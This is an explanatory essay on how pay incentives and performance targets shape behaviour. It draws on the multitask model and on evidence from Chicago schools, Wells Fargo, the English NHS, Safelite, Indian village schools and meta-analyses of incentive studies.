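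In this model, a bonus can help or harm the bank. With these numbers, each unit of bonus raises *x* by 1.33 and lowers *y* by 0.67, so the bank loses if a unit of *y* is worth more than twice as much as a unit of *x* and gains if it is worth less than that. If the tasks did not compete (*k* = 0), a bonus of 1 would raise *x* from 1 to 2, leave *y* at 1 and raise the total value from 4 to 5. If finishing calls made it easier to solve problems, *k* would be negative and the bonus would increase both *x* and *y*.

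The result also depends on the agent having some motive of her own. If *m* were zero, she would do nothing on flat pay, and a bonus of 1 would raise the value to the bank from 0 to 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom are explicit about this, writing that they assume teachers would teach some higher-level thinking without being paid extra for it. A designer who thinks that staff care only about money, and one who thinks that they care about the work, can reach opposite conclusions about the same bonus without either making a mistake in the algebra. (Whether a bonus can itself change *m* is a separate question.)

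If the phone system counts calls perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best value of −0.5 for *b*, meaning that the bank should charge agents for finishing calls. But agents could avoid the charge by not logging calls. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when people can freely lower their measured output, the best bonus can be zero, even for a useful task that the employer can measure reliably. They offer this as an explanation for why so many employers pay fixed wages, which had puzzled economists.

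Fast food offers some support for Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest to independent operators. The operators kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, a strong incentive to sell is safer to give to an operator, because he also bears the loss if he neglects the restaurant's long-term value. The pattern could also arise because people who buy a franchise differ from people who take a salaried job.

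### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe what happens to the bank's call count. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control something. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort whatever it monitors.

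The model illustrates the difference between Goodhart's point and Campbell's. On flat pay, *x* and *y* are equal for every agent, however strong or weak her motive, so a manager could use an agent's call count to judge how much effort she puts into difficult problems. After the bank introduces a bonus of 1, *x* is 2 and *y* is 0, but a manager who relies on the old pattern will believe that *y* is also 2. Goodhart's point is that the call count is no longer a reliable guide to effort on difficult problems. Campbell's point also includes the damage to the service, since *y* has fallen from 0.67 to 0.

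Writers often illustrate these laws with stories that have little evidence behind them. In the most popular one, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people began to breed cobras for the money, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments stopped. People usually tell it without a date, an official's name or any document from the time. The similar story of a Soviet factory that made one gigantic nail to meet a target set by weight seems to come from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Both stories may illustrate the laws well, but they can't show that gaming happens or how common it is. Better evidence comes from schools in Chicago, a large American bank and the English health service.

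### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Pupils in Chicago's public schools take a multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, every May. Until 1996 teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how a child was getting on. The city then put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national standard in reading. If a school on probation did not improve, the city could dismiss or reassign all its staff. The city also began to hold back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score.

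In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt analysed pupils' answers to every test question in the third to seventh grades between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes. They looked for classes whose scores jumped in one year and then rose little or fell in the next, and for suspicious answers, such as a group of weak pupils all giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. These two signs were almost unrelated in most classes, but sudden jumps were far more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, and estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5% of classes each year.

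The true rate of cheating was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method caught it less than 60% of the time. When they simulated a good teacher whose pupils made equally large gains, it wrongly flagged cheating in only 2% of cases.

In spring 2002 the city let Jacob and Levitt test their method for detecting cheating. Officials retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the normal exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The classes they had judged most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city's average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain was only 12.6. Classes with large gains but normal answers had gained 20.6 points, and their gain on the retest was 21.1. This difference is hard to explain without cheating.

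Cheating also increased where the new rules made high scores matter more. On any one test, 1.1% of classes met Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition of cheating. The two reforms raised that rate by roughly 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points in classes whose earlier results were well below average. The rate did not change significantly in classes well above average, which were at little risk from either reform. Teachers with two grades in one room, who would have had to alter two different tests, were 65% less likely to cheat. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of pupils whose scores counted officially made cheating about 20% more likely.

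Because the reforms applied across the whole city, this evidence comes from comparing classes that had more at stake with classes that had less. Something else that affected only weak classes after 1996 could have contributed. But the other findings support the same conclusion, since teachers cheated more when they had more to gain and less when cheating was harder. The teachers were also responding to a mild threat, because the city did not replace the staff of any elementary school during those years.

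### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

For more than a decade, the American bank Wells Fargo had a reward rule that contradicted its stated aim. In its 2012 statement of values, the bank said that it started with what the customer needed, "not with what we want to sell them". In its 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, which settled a criminal investigation, it admitted that its retail division had pressed employees to sell large volumes of products, often with little regard for whether customers needed them. It agreed to pay $3 billion.

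According to *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), managers gave branches quotas for the number and types of products sold. If a branch missed its daily target, the shortfall was added to the next day's. Personal bankers could earn bonuses of up to 15 to 20% of their salary. In early 2012, according to the independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (Wells Fargo, 2017), a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could receive $250 for the quarter, rising to $500 for eleven sales a day and $800 for thirteen.

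Going from nine to thirteen sales a day adds about 250 sales in a quarter, so the additional $550 is a little over $2 per extra sale. That seems a small reward for forging a customer's signature. The directors found that employees who had broken the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses. Managers ranked branches against one another, some telephoned their staff several times a day about sales, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed their goals. Here, as in Kerr's insurance office, the penalties seem to have influenced employees more than the extra pay did.

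The bank tried to ensure that sales were real, but employees faked the evidence, which people inside the bank called "gaming". The bank gave full credit only for new accounts that contained money, so employees moved customers' money into them without permission or put in their own. It gave credit for a bill-payment service only once the customer had made a payment, so employees encouraged customers to make tiny ones. Some employees changed customers' telephone numbers and email addresses so that the bank's satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach them.

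Managers mostly blamed the problem on the character of individual employees. A spokesman said that the bank had found "a breakdown in a small number of our team members". Between 2011 and 2016 the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300 of them, yet the behaviour continued. At least 30% of the division's staff left every year from 2011 to 2015, and new employees took up the same practices. One would expect this if the rule was a main cause. It was not the only cause, since gaming was much worse in California and Arizona, where some managers applied especially heavy pressure.

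The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to reach. It rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank had eased the goals. But newspapers had exposed the practices in 2013 and the bank had begun to watch its staff more closely, so these figures can't show how much of the recovery came from easier goals.

The head of the retail division refused to change the sales model fundamentally, though regional leaders complained about it. She also rejected a colleague's suggestion in 2012 that the bank stop paying for accounts that never held money. According to the directors, her division's leaders feared that stricter standards would also reduce sales of products that customers did use, and they regarded bad accounts as an unavoidable by-product rather than a goal.

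She was also responding to an incentive, as the branch staff were responding to hers. Her pay depended partly on growth in the number of products per household, which the bank reported to investors as proof of its success. One executive wrote in 2012 that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". Investors who trusted the published figure were relying in part on accounts that some customers did not know they had.

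### Targets in the English health service

In the 2000s the English health service combined numerical targets with serious threats to managers who missed them. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) called this "targets and terror" and argued that such systems rest on two assumptions: that the measured part can stand for the whole, and that measurement problems and gaming do not matter.

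The Welsh health service had similar funding and goals to England's but did not put the same pressure on managers. According to LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, hospital waiting times had fallen in England by 2002 and risen in Wales. Some of the reported improvement may have been false, because Bevan's colleagues at the health inspectorate found signs that English hospitals and ambulance services were gaming their ratings. Bevan nevertheless defended the policy in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), arguing that targets had brought real improvements in care.

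The ambulance service shows how behaviour depends on exactly what a target measures. Its main target was to reach life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and it had no target for "green" patients, who did not need immediate help. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that many of these patients waited several hours. Reviewers later changed the target for the most urgent calls to seven minutes and counted the time until the right vehicle arrived, so a service could no longer meet the target by sending something quick but unsuitable. They did not consider abolishing targets, because the public would have concluded that the government did not care.

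The best evidence concerns hospital emergency departments. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that from 2004 hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours. The government later reduced the target to 95%. Managers who missed it risked losing their jobs, and critics feared that this pressure would lead doctors to make worse decisions.

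In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye tested this by comparing how patients' departures bunched around the four-hour limit with an estimate of the pattern without it. They found that the target led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital. It also cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes, and mortality fell by 14%. In an earlier draft, they compared patients of differing severity and hospitals with differing degrees of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had saved the lives.

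The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the risk of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7% among affected patients. This is a relative fall of about 3%, so the 14% presumably refers to a shorter period. Even the smaller figure would mean about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost similar to that of treatments the NHS routinely funds.

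In the two-task model, the measured task was valuable in itself and did not crowd out enough good care to cancel the benefit. The four-hour target saved lives, but someone who judged it only by the decisions it distorted would have wanted to abolish it, and no one could tell from the percentage of patients seen in time whether it saved anyone.

### Is better-aligned pay enough?

The obvious lesson from Kerr is to reward what one wants. In the model, this works well if the bank can measure everything. If it finds a reliable way to measure problem-solving and pays a bonus of 1 for both tasks, the agent puts 1.33 into each, and the value to the bank rises to 5.33, twice what it gets from flat pay.

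In *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), the management scholar Jean-François Manzoni argues that people have taken this lesson too far. He says researchers in accounting and management control have gradually reduced the reward system to bonus plans. They treat measuring and paying for a behaviour as enough to produce it, and neglect the other ways companies influence their staff. He adds that intensive efforts to align pay with goals may be self-fulfilling, and therefore counterproductive. For example, if managers assume their staff will do only what the bonus covers, staff may start to behave that way.

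This is a fairer criticism of Kerr's readers than of Kerr, who counts prestige, fear of a lawsuit and getting home alive among the rewards. The cases also support it. Wells Fargo repeatedly tried to pay for accounts that customers would use, and its employees faked the signs of use. There may be no reliable measure of whether a customer needs an account, and changing the bonus cannot create one.

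Other repairs leave the bonus unchanged. In Chicago, teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, and Jacob and Levitt thought proper safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost. They doubted that any safeguard could stop every kind, since other researchers had found schools feeding pupils more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during tests.

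Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The bank could pay some agents by the call for simple questions, such as balance requests, and pay others a flat wage to handle difficult problems. Nobody would then lose money by spending half an hour with a customer. But somebody has to decide which calls are difficult. If the bank counts a transferred call as a finished one, an agent on £1.50 a call can pass every awkward customer to her salaried colleagues after ten seconds instead of hanging up.

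## How much incentives change what people do

The Chicago teachers and the Wells Fargo bankers attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so their cases can't show how strongly people usually respond to a reward rule. Success stories often can't show this either. Condly et al. (2003) read hundreds of studies and found that about 83% of the published ones on incentive programmes had no information about performance before the programme began.

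Two studies with good comparisons, one of American windscreen fitters and one of Indian village teachers, found that incentives had large effects. But a review of 44 economics studies, including these two, found an average effect close to zero. These findings are compatible, because we can infer little about any one workplace from an average over very different studies.

### Piece rates at Safelite

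Until January 1994 Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, paid its fitters by the hour. Over about the next eighteen months, its new managers moved them in stages to a piece rate (a payment for each unit of work) that averaged $20 a window. The company guaranteed roughly $11 an hour to anyone whose piece-rate earnings for the week came to less. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analysed the company's computer records for 3,707 fitters over 19 months.

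Fitters on hourly pay averaged 2.69 windows in an eight-hour day, and fitters on piece rates averaged 3.23, which is 20% more. This comparison could mislead because demand for car glass depends on the weather and on how much people drive, and the company switched its low-wage areas to piece rates first. Once Lazear allowed for the month and the year, the gain was about 43% (0.36 in logarithms). When he compared each fitter only with the same person's earlier record, the gain was about 22% (0.20 in logarithms). A change in staff can't explain this second gain, so he attributed it to extra effort. Lazear's 2000 published version gives the total gain as 44%.

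A new scheme can raise output for a while because it is new. At Safelite, however, the gain from piece rates grew from 29% at the switch to about 55% after a year, although this estimate doesn't separate effort from changes in staff.

Lazear did not assign fitters to the two schemes at random, so his 20% would include the effect of anything else that changed in a branch at the same time as the pay. It may also include the effect of fitters' fear of losing their jobs. At the average rates, a fitter had to install 4.4 windows in eight hours to earn more than the guarantee, and Lazear reports that many ended up on it. Another window brought those fitters no extra money that week. If they worked faster anyway, this fear is one likely reason, and Lazear thinks the company may have become less tolerant of people who kept needing the guarantee.

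### Who stays and who leaves

Lazear attributes most of the remaining gain to sorting, though part of it could reflect which fitters the company moved to piece rates first. Under hourly pay, fast and slow fitters earned about the same, so the fast ones had a reason to leave. The piece rate gave them a reason to stay, and the guarantee meant that slow fitters were no worse off.

The records partly support this explanation. The switch raised the share of fitters who left each month by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly a fifth, but it made fast fitters less likely to leave compared with slow ones. The evidence on recruitment is weaker. On piece rates, fitters who joined after the switch installed 3.00 windows a day, compared with 3.17 for those who had joined earlier. Lazear argues that the newcomers were better after accounting for their inexperience.

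Paid sick hours fell by almost 60% after the switch to piece rates, but individual fitters took about as much sick leave as before. Nearly all of the fall came from sorting, as people who took a lot of sick leave left the firm and people who took little joined. A manager who looked only at the total would have wrongly concluded that piece rates made fitters more conscientious.

Sorting can matter this much because people in the same job differ greatly in productivity. Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, cite a study of unionised supermarket cashiers who received no performance pay. A cashier at the 90th percentile scanned items 21% faster than one at the 10th. A company that attracted more of the fast cashiers could raise its output a good deal without persuading anyone to work harder.

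Higher pay per piece does not always attract better workers. In *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack ran an experiment with casual workers in rural Malawi. They asked for the lowest piece rate each person would accept and set the rate partly at random, which let them separate the effect of the rate from the effect of who took the job. A higher rate increased output but did not attract more productive workers, and the men it brought in were less productive on average. This may be because slower workers need a higher rate to match what they could earn elsewhere. Someone who could earn $2 a day elsewhere needs 10 cents a piece if he can finish twenty pieces a day, but 20 cents if he can finish only ten. Safelite's change was different because it replaced a flat wage with a piece rate.

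### Photographs of teachers

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs small village schools with one teacher each, which close whenever the teacher is absent. In August 2003 researchers found 44% of the teachers absent. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes what happened when the charity began paying teachers for attendance.

That September, the charity gave cameras to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera recorded the date and time. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. The teacher's monthly pay in rupees was:

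500 + 50 × (days worked − 10), with a minimum of 500

These teachers therefore earned 500 rupees for ten days' work or fewer, 1,000 for twenty days and 1,300 for twenty-six. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received 1,000 rupees however often they came. The charity reminded them that it could dismiss them for repeated absence, but it dismissed nobody during the study.

Over the next 30 months, researchers who visited without warning found 21% of the teachers with cameras absent, against 42% in the comparison schools. Almost a quarter of the comparison teachers were absent for more than half of the visits, and none of the teachers with cameras were. The schools that got cameras were chosen at random, so this comparison is more reliable than the one at Safelite. The gap had narrowed when the researchers monitored the schools again three to four years into the scheme, with attendance at 72%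 in the camera schools and 61% in the others.

The cameras could have worked without the money, since they also let the charity know exactly who was absent. Duflo and colleagues used the monthly pay formula to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the monitoring, which did not change from day to day. Suppose a teacher has worked only five days by the 21st of a month with 26 working days. Even if she comes every remaining day, she will reach only ten days and earn the minimum of 500 rupees, so she has no financial reason to come. When the next month begins, her count returns to zero and each day can again help her earn a bonus.

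Teachers in this position were noticeably more likely to come to school once the new month began, while teachers who had already passed ten days showed no such jump. A strict supervisor would, if anything, have produced the opposite pattern, by frightening the teachers with the worst records. Duflo and colleagues then used the daily records to model teachers' decisions, in most versions without data from the comparison schools. When they set the bonus to zero, the best versions closely predicted attendance in those schools, which suggests that money alone could account for the difference. The researchers estimated that a 10% larger bonus would increase days worked by 2 to 3%.

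### The average of 44 studies

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, a working paper whose latest version dates from November 2022, collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. Some studies had measured school grades, others blood donations or scores in a game, so Cala and colleagues needed a common scale. They chose the partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together after allowing for the other factors in an analysis. Here the two things are the incentive and performance. The formula is:

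r = t / √(t² + df)

In this formula, *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are roughly the number of observations.

Safelite's simple comparison, which allows for no other factors, is an example. The difference of 0.54 windows a day has a standard error of about 0.017, so *t* is about 31. With about 29,500 degrees of freedom, the correlation is 31/√(31² + 29,500), or 0.18. Cala and colleagues follow a guideline that treats correlations below 0.07 as negligible, below 0.17 as small and above 0.33 as large. By that guideline, the scheme's effect was only slightly larger than "small", even though the scheme coincided with a 20% rise in output. The correlation is low because output varied so much between fitters and between months. The extra half a window a day was a fifth of the average but only about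 a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results are spread.

The 1,568 estimates average 0.046, which is probably too high because of publication bias. Researchers who expect incentives to work may leave a disappointing result unpublished or reanalyse the data until they get a better one, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. Nobody can count the missing results, but Cala and colleagues looked for two signs of them.

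A link between the size of estimates and their uncertainty is one sign that researchers have discarded low results. Imprecise estimates should be scattered evenly above and below the true effect, so if researchers discard the low ones, the rest will be too high on average. In the simplest test, Cala and colleagues found that the expected estimate was 0.032 plus 0.319 times its standard error. The average standard error was 0.045, which adds 0.014 and gives the observed average of 0.046. The corrected average, for an estimate with no uncertainty, is therefore 0.032. Ten other methods gave corrected averages between 0.013 and 0.035.

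The other sign is an excess of results that are only just statistically significant. Researchers usually require a *t*-statistic of at least 1.96. About as many estimates should by chance fall within 0.05 below that threshold as within 0.05 above it, but Cala and colleagues found 29 just above and only 4 just below.

Cala and colleagues estimated the average effect for different kinds of study, allowing for publication bias and differences in method. For field experiments it was −0.009, which is effectively zero. For laboratory experiments it was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.14. Larger rewards did not work better than small ones. In a column for VoxEU, they argue that policies such as paying people to be vaccinated against Covid-19 may be less effective than many people think.

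### What the average leaves out

This result is a serious problem for anyone who claims that money reliably improves performance. It is much less informative about what a particular employer should expect. Only 147 of the 1,568 estimates concern performance at work. For these, the corrected average is 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. If output varied as much as it did at Safelite, such correlations would mean the following:

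| Correlation | Where it comes from | Change in windows per day | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | Lower end of the range for work | −0.12 | −4% |
| 0.03 | Corrected average for work | +0.09 | +3% |
| 0.07 | Corrected average for laboratories | +0.21 | +8% |
| 0.10 | Upper end of the range for work | +0.30 | +11% |
| 0.18 | Safelite's simple comparison | +0.54 | +20% |

The evidence on work is therefore compatible with anything from a modest loss to a gain that would delight most employers. Cala and colleagues acknowledge that a partial correlation measures statistical rather than economic importance, and they rely on the guideline to infer the second from the first. But an 8% rise in output would be far from negligible to a company with Safelite's costs.

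Incentives can also have strong effects in a few places even when the average effect is near zero. If they produced a correlation of 0.2 in one job out of ten and had no effect in the other nine, the average would be 0.02. Serious gaming can also produce a tiny correlation. Suppose a reform raises the share of classes in which teachers cheat from 1.1% to 1.6%, about the rise seen in Chicago's weaker classes. Cheating would rise by almost half, but the correlation between the reform and cheating would be about 0.02.

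It is unclear why the average is so low. Crowding out is one possibility, although Cala and colleagues found similarly weak effects for interesting and dull tasks, which doesn't fit that theory well. People may also concentrate on the reward and lose track of the task. Or the experiments may be too small and their measures too poor to detect real effects. Cala and colleagues cite a survey of 82 related papers in which the median group size was 15.

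Other reviews have been more favourable to incentives. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) pooled 146 studies. In the 116 that tested individual incentives, people with an incentive outperformed people without one by 0.32 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16. Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022) also found a positive effect. Cala and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they corrected for publication bias and because 83% of the estimates in the 2022 review came from laboratories, where incentives seem to work better.

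The laboratory explanation can't be complete, since Garbers and Konradt found slightly larger effects in the field (0.34) than in the laboratory (0.29). Publication bias is a stronger explanation. According to Cala and colleagues, none of the psychologists' reviews corrected for it, so their averages are probably too high. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work* (2023), a meta-analysis of studies in public administration, reports a small positive effect that varies with the outcome, the level of government and the part of the world. A small positive average effect with wide variation seems most likely for paid work in general, so a manager interested in one job would do better to test the scheme there.

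### What "people respond to incentives" can mean

Economists often say that people respond to incentives. This can mean that a reward rule changes what people do, that it improves the result the designer measures, or that it serves the designer's aim.

There is strong evidence that incentives change behaviour. A teacher in Rajasthan who starts coming to school when her attendance count goes back to zero and a teacher in Chicago who alters an answer sheet are both responding to the rules. Many early studies covered routine work, but Hoffman and Stanton report that more recent ones have found responses to performance pay in teaching, medicine and law. This finding is of little use to a designer by itself, because the designer also needs to predict which behaviour will change.

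The measured result improved at Safelite and in Rajasthan, but the corrected averages give little reason to expect the same everywhere. A result may also improve because the staff changed, as happened with sick leave at Safelite.

To check whether the Indian scheme served its aim, Duflo and colleagues compared the photographs with 1,337 surprise visits of their own. The two agreed 80% of the time. In another 13% of cases, the researchers found the school open but the photographs did not qualify, often because they were less than five hours apart. In only 4%, a teacher had left in the middle of the day and still produced valid photographs. Gaming was therefore rare, and some teachers may have lost pay for days they had taught.

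The teachers did not teach less to make up for coming more often. When the schools were open, the researchers were as likely to find a teacher teaching in a camera school as in a comparison school. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in tests. After two and a half years, they were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a formal primary school, which required passing a test.

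Safelite's aim was presumably profit. An individual fitter produced 20% more on piece rates and earned 9.6% more, so each window cost the company less in wages. But paying by the window also rewards careless work. If a windscreen broke because of bad fitting, the company made the fitter pay for the new glass and install it unpaid. It could do this because most faults showed up quickly and it knew who had done each job. Lazear concluded that the choice of pay scheme matters, not that piece rates are good. Companies that keep hourly wages may have work that is expensive to measure, or may care more about quality than speed.

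The Indian scheme also suited its setting. Duflo and colleagues argue that paying for attendance can improve learning if the hardest part for a teacher is getting to school, and teaching takes little extra effort once she is there. That seems to have been true in Rajasthan. Paying the agents on a bank's help line for attendance would probably help customers much less, because the agents are already at their desks when they hang up.

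## What people say moves them, compared with what does

A manager who wants to know how her staff will respond to a rule could ask them. An agent on a bank's help line might say that she stays on difficult calls because she likes solving problems, and that a bonus would make no difference. This may be true, or it may only be what she would like to be true. A manager who doesn't ask has to guess, and people tend to overestimate how much others are motivated by rewards such as pay.

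### Guessing at other people's motives

In a survey of 486 people preparing for the American law school entrance test, 64% said they wanted a legal career because the law interested them. Only 12% thought this was true of their peers, and 62% thought their peers were motivated by money. In *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, Heath (1999) calls this pattern the extrinsic incentives bias. People think others care more than they themselves do about things like pay and job security, and less about things like learning.

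Heath asked 74 business students in Chicago to rank eight motives for themselves, then predict how other groups had ranked them. One group was Citibank customer service representatives, whose work resembles that of the agents on the bank's help line.

| Rank | What the students predicted | What the representatives said |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay | Developing skills |
| 2 | Job security | Accomplishing something worthwhile |
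| 3 | Fringe benefits | Learning new things |
| 4 | Praise from the supervisor | Fringe benefits |
| 5 | Feeling good about oneself | Job security |
| 6 | Developing skills | Feeling good about oneself |
| 7 | Accomplishing something worthwhile | Pay |
| 8 | Learning new things | Praise from the supervisor |

Only 22% of the students ranked an extrinsic motive first for themselves, but 85% predicted that the representatives would. Heath had promised $10 to anyone whose predictions matched the representatives' own rankings reasonably well. About half the students expected to win, but 12% did. If they had handed in their rankings of their own motives as their predictions, 62% would have won.

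To check whether the students were just flattering themselves, Heath asked another class to rate how admirable each motive was. The bias remained after he allowed for those ratings. It also appeared inside Citibank, where representatives overestimated how much a typical colleague cared about extrinsic rewards, and thought even a friend on their own team cared more about such rewards than they themselves did. Heath suggests the bias arises partly because outsiders can easily see pay, while the person who receives it gets used to it. Outsiders also judge a job by their own tastes. The bias was much weaker when students predicted the motives of a classmate whose job appealed to them.

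A manager with this bias might offer a bonus when her staff would have preferred more interesting work or better feedback. She might also present a good bonus badly. Heath gave students three ways to present a $1,000 bonus, and they thought the best one for employees was to point out what the money would buy, such as a down payment on a car, rather than to say that it showed how much the company valued them.

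But Heath compared the students' predictions with what the representatives said, not with what they did. He argues that the students were probably the ones in error, because they only had to predict answers and could have allowed for the representatives flattering themselves. This shows that the students misjudged the answers, but not that pay has little effect on the representatives. There were also only 29 representatives, all with more than two years in the job, so people who cared most about money may already have left.

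Even an honest ranking of motives would not predict how an agent responds to a bonus. In the two-task model, a bonus for finishing calls adds the same amount of effort on finishing them whether the agent's intrinsic motivation is weak or strong, as long as she still does some of both tasks. An agent can truthfully say she cares far more about solving problems than about money and still rush her calls when the bank pays for speed.

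Rynes, Gerhart and Minette (2004), in *The importance of pay in employee motivation*, consider pay an important general motivator and give reasons why managers might underestimate it. The paper's subtitle refers to discrepancies between what people say and what they do. A manager who takes staff surveys at face value risks this mistake, while one who relies on hunches risks the opposite error, which Heath describes.

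### Paying for a nuclear waste site

In the best-known survey on the subject, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives the figures from their 1997 article. Of 305 residents, 50.8% were willing to accept the site without payment, but only 24.6% when offered money. In another survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The amount of money offered made no difference.

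The offer of money cut support for the site by half, which could not have happened if money were just one more advantage. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the drop to payment crowding out the residents' sense of civic duty. But the residents were answering a question, and their answers would not determine whether they were paid or had waste buried near them. Some who would have taken the money may have been embarrassed to say so. The original 50.8% is open to the same doubt, because some residents may have agreed to the site to seem public-spirited.

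How much this matters depends on the decision. If the government needs residents to approve the site at a public meeting, what they are willing to say in front of their neighbours is part of the behaviour it has to predict. Those public statements would matter much less if each household could accept or refuse a cheque in private.

### Lacetera's explanation

The economist Nicola Lacetera thinks the difference between what people say and what they do explains much of the disagreement about whether rewards backfire. In IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, he reviews research on rewarding people for helping others, with blood donation as his main example. He argues that the studies finding harm relied on what people said they would do, and that most of their participants knew they were being observed. The studies finding gains recorded the behaviour of people who did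 not know they were being observed. When asked about payment for a good deed, people may give the respectable answer, or the one that lets them think well of themselves.

The two groups of studies also differ in other ways, as Lacetera acknowledges. Many of the rewards that worked were gifts such as T-shirts, which people may take as thanks rather than payment. Donors were often used to receiving them, whereas the surveys asked about unfamiliar schemes. The American Red Cross also gives small rewards to everyone who turns up at some blood drives, whether or not they donate, so nobody gains by lying about their health. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap, so the type of data may not explain all of it. Lacetera also warns against generalising beyond the settings researchers have studied.

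Laboratory experiments are a problem for his explanation, because the participants usually play for real money and researchers record their choices. In *Psychological foundations of incentives*, the economists Ernst Fehr and Armin Falk present experimental evidence that people's wish to respond in kind to good or bad treatment can severely weaken some incentives. They add that where people care about approval, an incentive can permanently reduce their willingness to follow a rule, even after the incentive is removed.

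Lacetera could reply that people in a laboratory know they are being observed and may hide their interest in money. But the Indian teachers whose attendance he cites as a success knew that a camera recorded them twice a day. If observation made people hide their response to money, incentives should look weaker in laboratories than in the field. Cala and colleagues found the reverse across their 44 studies, though these covered school and work as well as charity. Lacetera's point gives good reason to distrust the Swiss percentages, but it does not refute crowding out.

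### Experts predict the effect of 15 incentives

In *What Motivates Effort*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid 9,861 workers on Amazon's online job marketplace $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, with a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. Before DellaVigna and Pope had seen the full results, 208 academics, mostly specialists in behaviour, saw the scores from three versions and forecast the scores for the other 15. The table shows seven of the 18 versions.

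| Added to the $1 fee | Average score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,521 | Shown to the experts |
| A gift of 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,709 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | Over 200 points too low |
| 1 cent to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,907 | 1,894 |
| 10 cents to the Red Cross per 100 points | 1,918 | About 80 points too high |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | Shown to the experts |
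| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | Shown to the experts |

The experts were most wrong about the smallest payment, a cent per 1,000 points. About 35% of them expected it to insult workers so much that they would do less than they did for no bonus, but workers did 24% more. These experts underestimated other people's interest in money, which Heath's students had overestimated. A quarter of the experts also thought that telling workers how others had scored, or would score, would beat a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points. Such messages did help, but less than even a cent per 1,000 points.

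The experts' error was understandable. DellaVigna and Pope pooled six earlier papers on very low pay, all of which measured effort, and these also implied a much lower score than participants achieved. Either those papers exaggerate the harm or key-pressing is an unusual task. Few people press keys for pleasure, so there may have been little intrinsic motivation for a cent to crowd out, and the result is weak evidence about blood donors or teachers.

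Forecasts were still useful when combined. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) reports that the average of all the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts gave a large improvement. Senior professors did no better than junior ones, and experts who had worked on a particular kind of incentive did not predict its effect any better.

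DellaVigna and Pope also asked 762 workers from the same marketplace to make forecasts. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* puts the workers' average error at 271 points, against 169 for the professors. But the workers were better at ranking the versions, and their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the real one, against 0.83 for the professors. The workers were predicting what other workers would do, and asking participants for such predictions may be more useful than asking them to describe their own motives.

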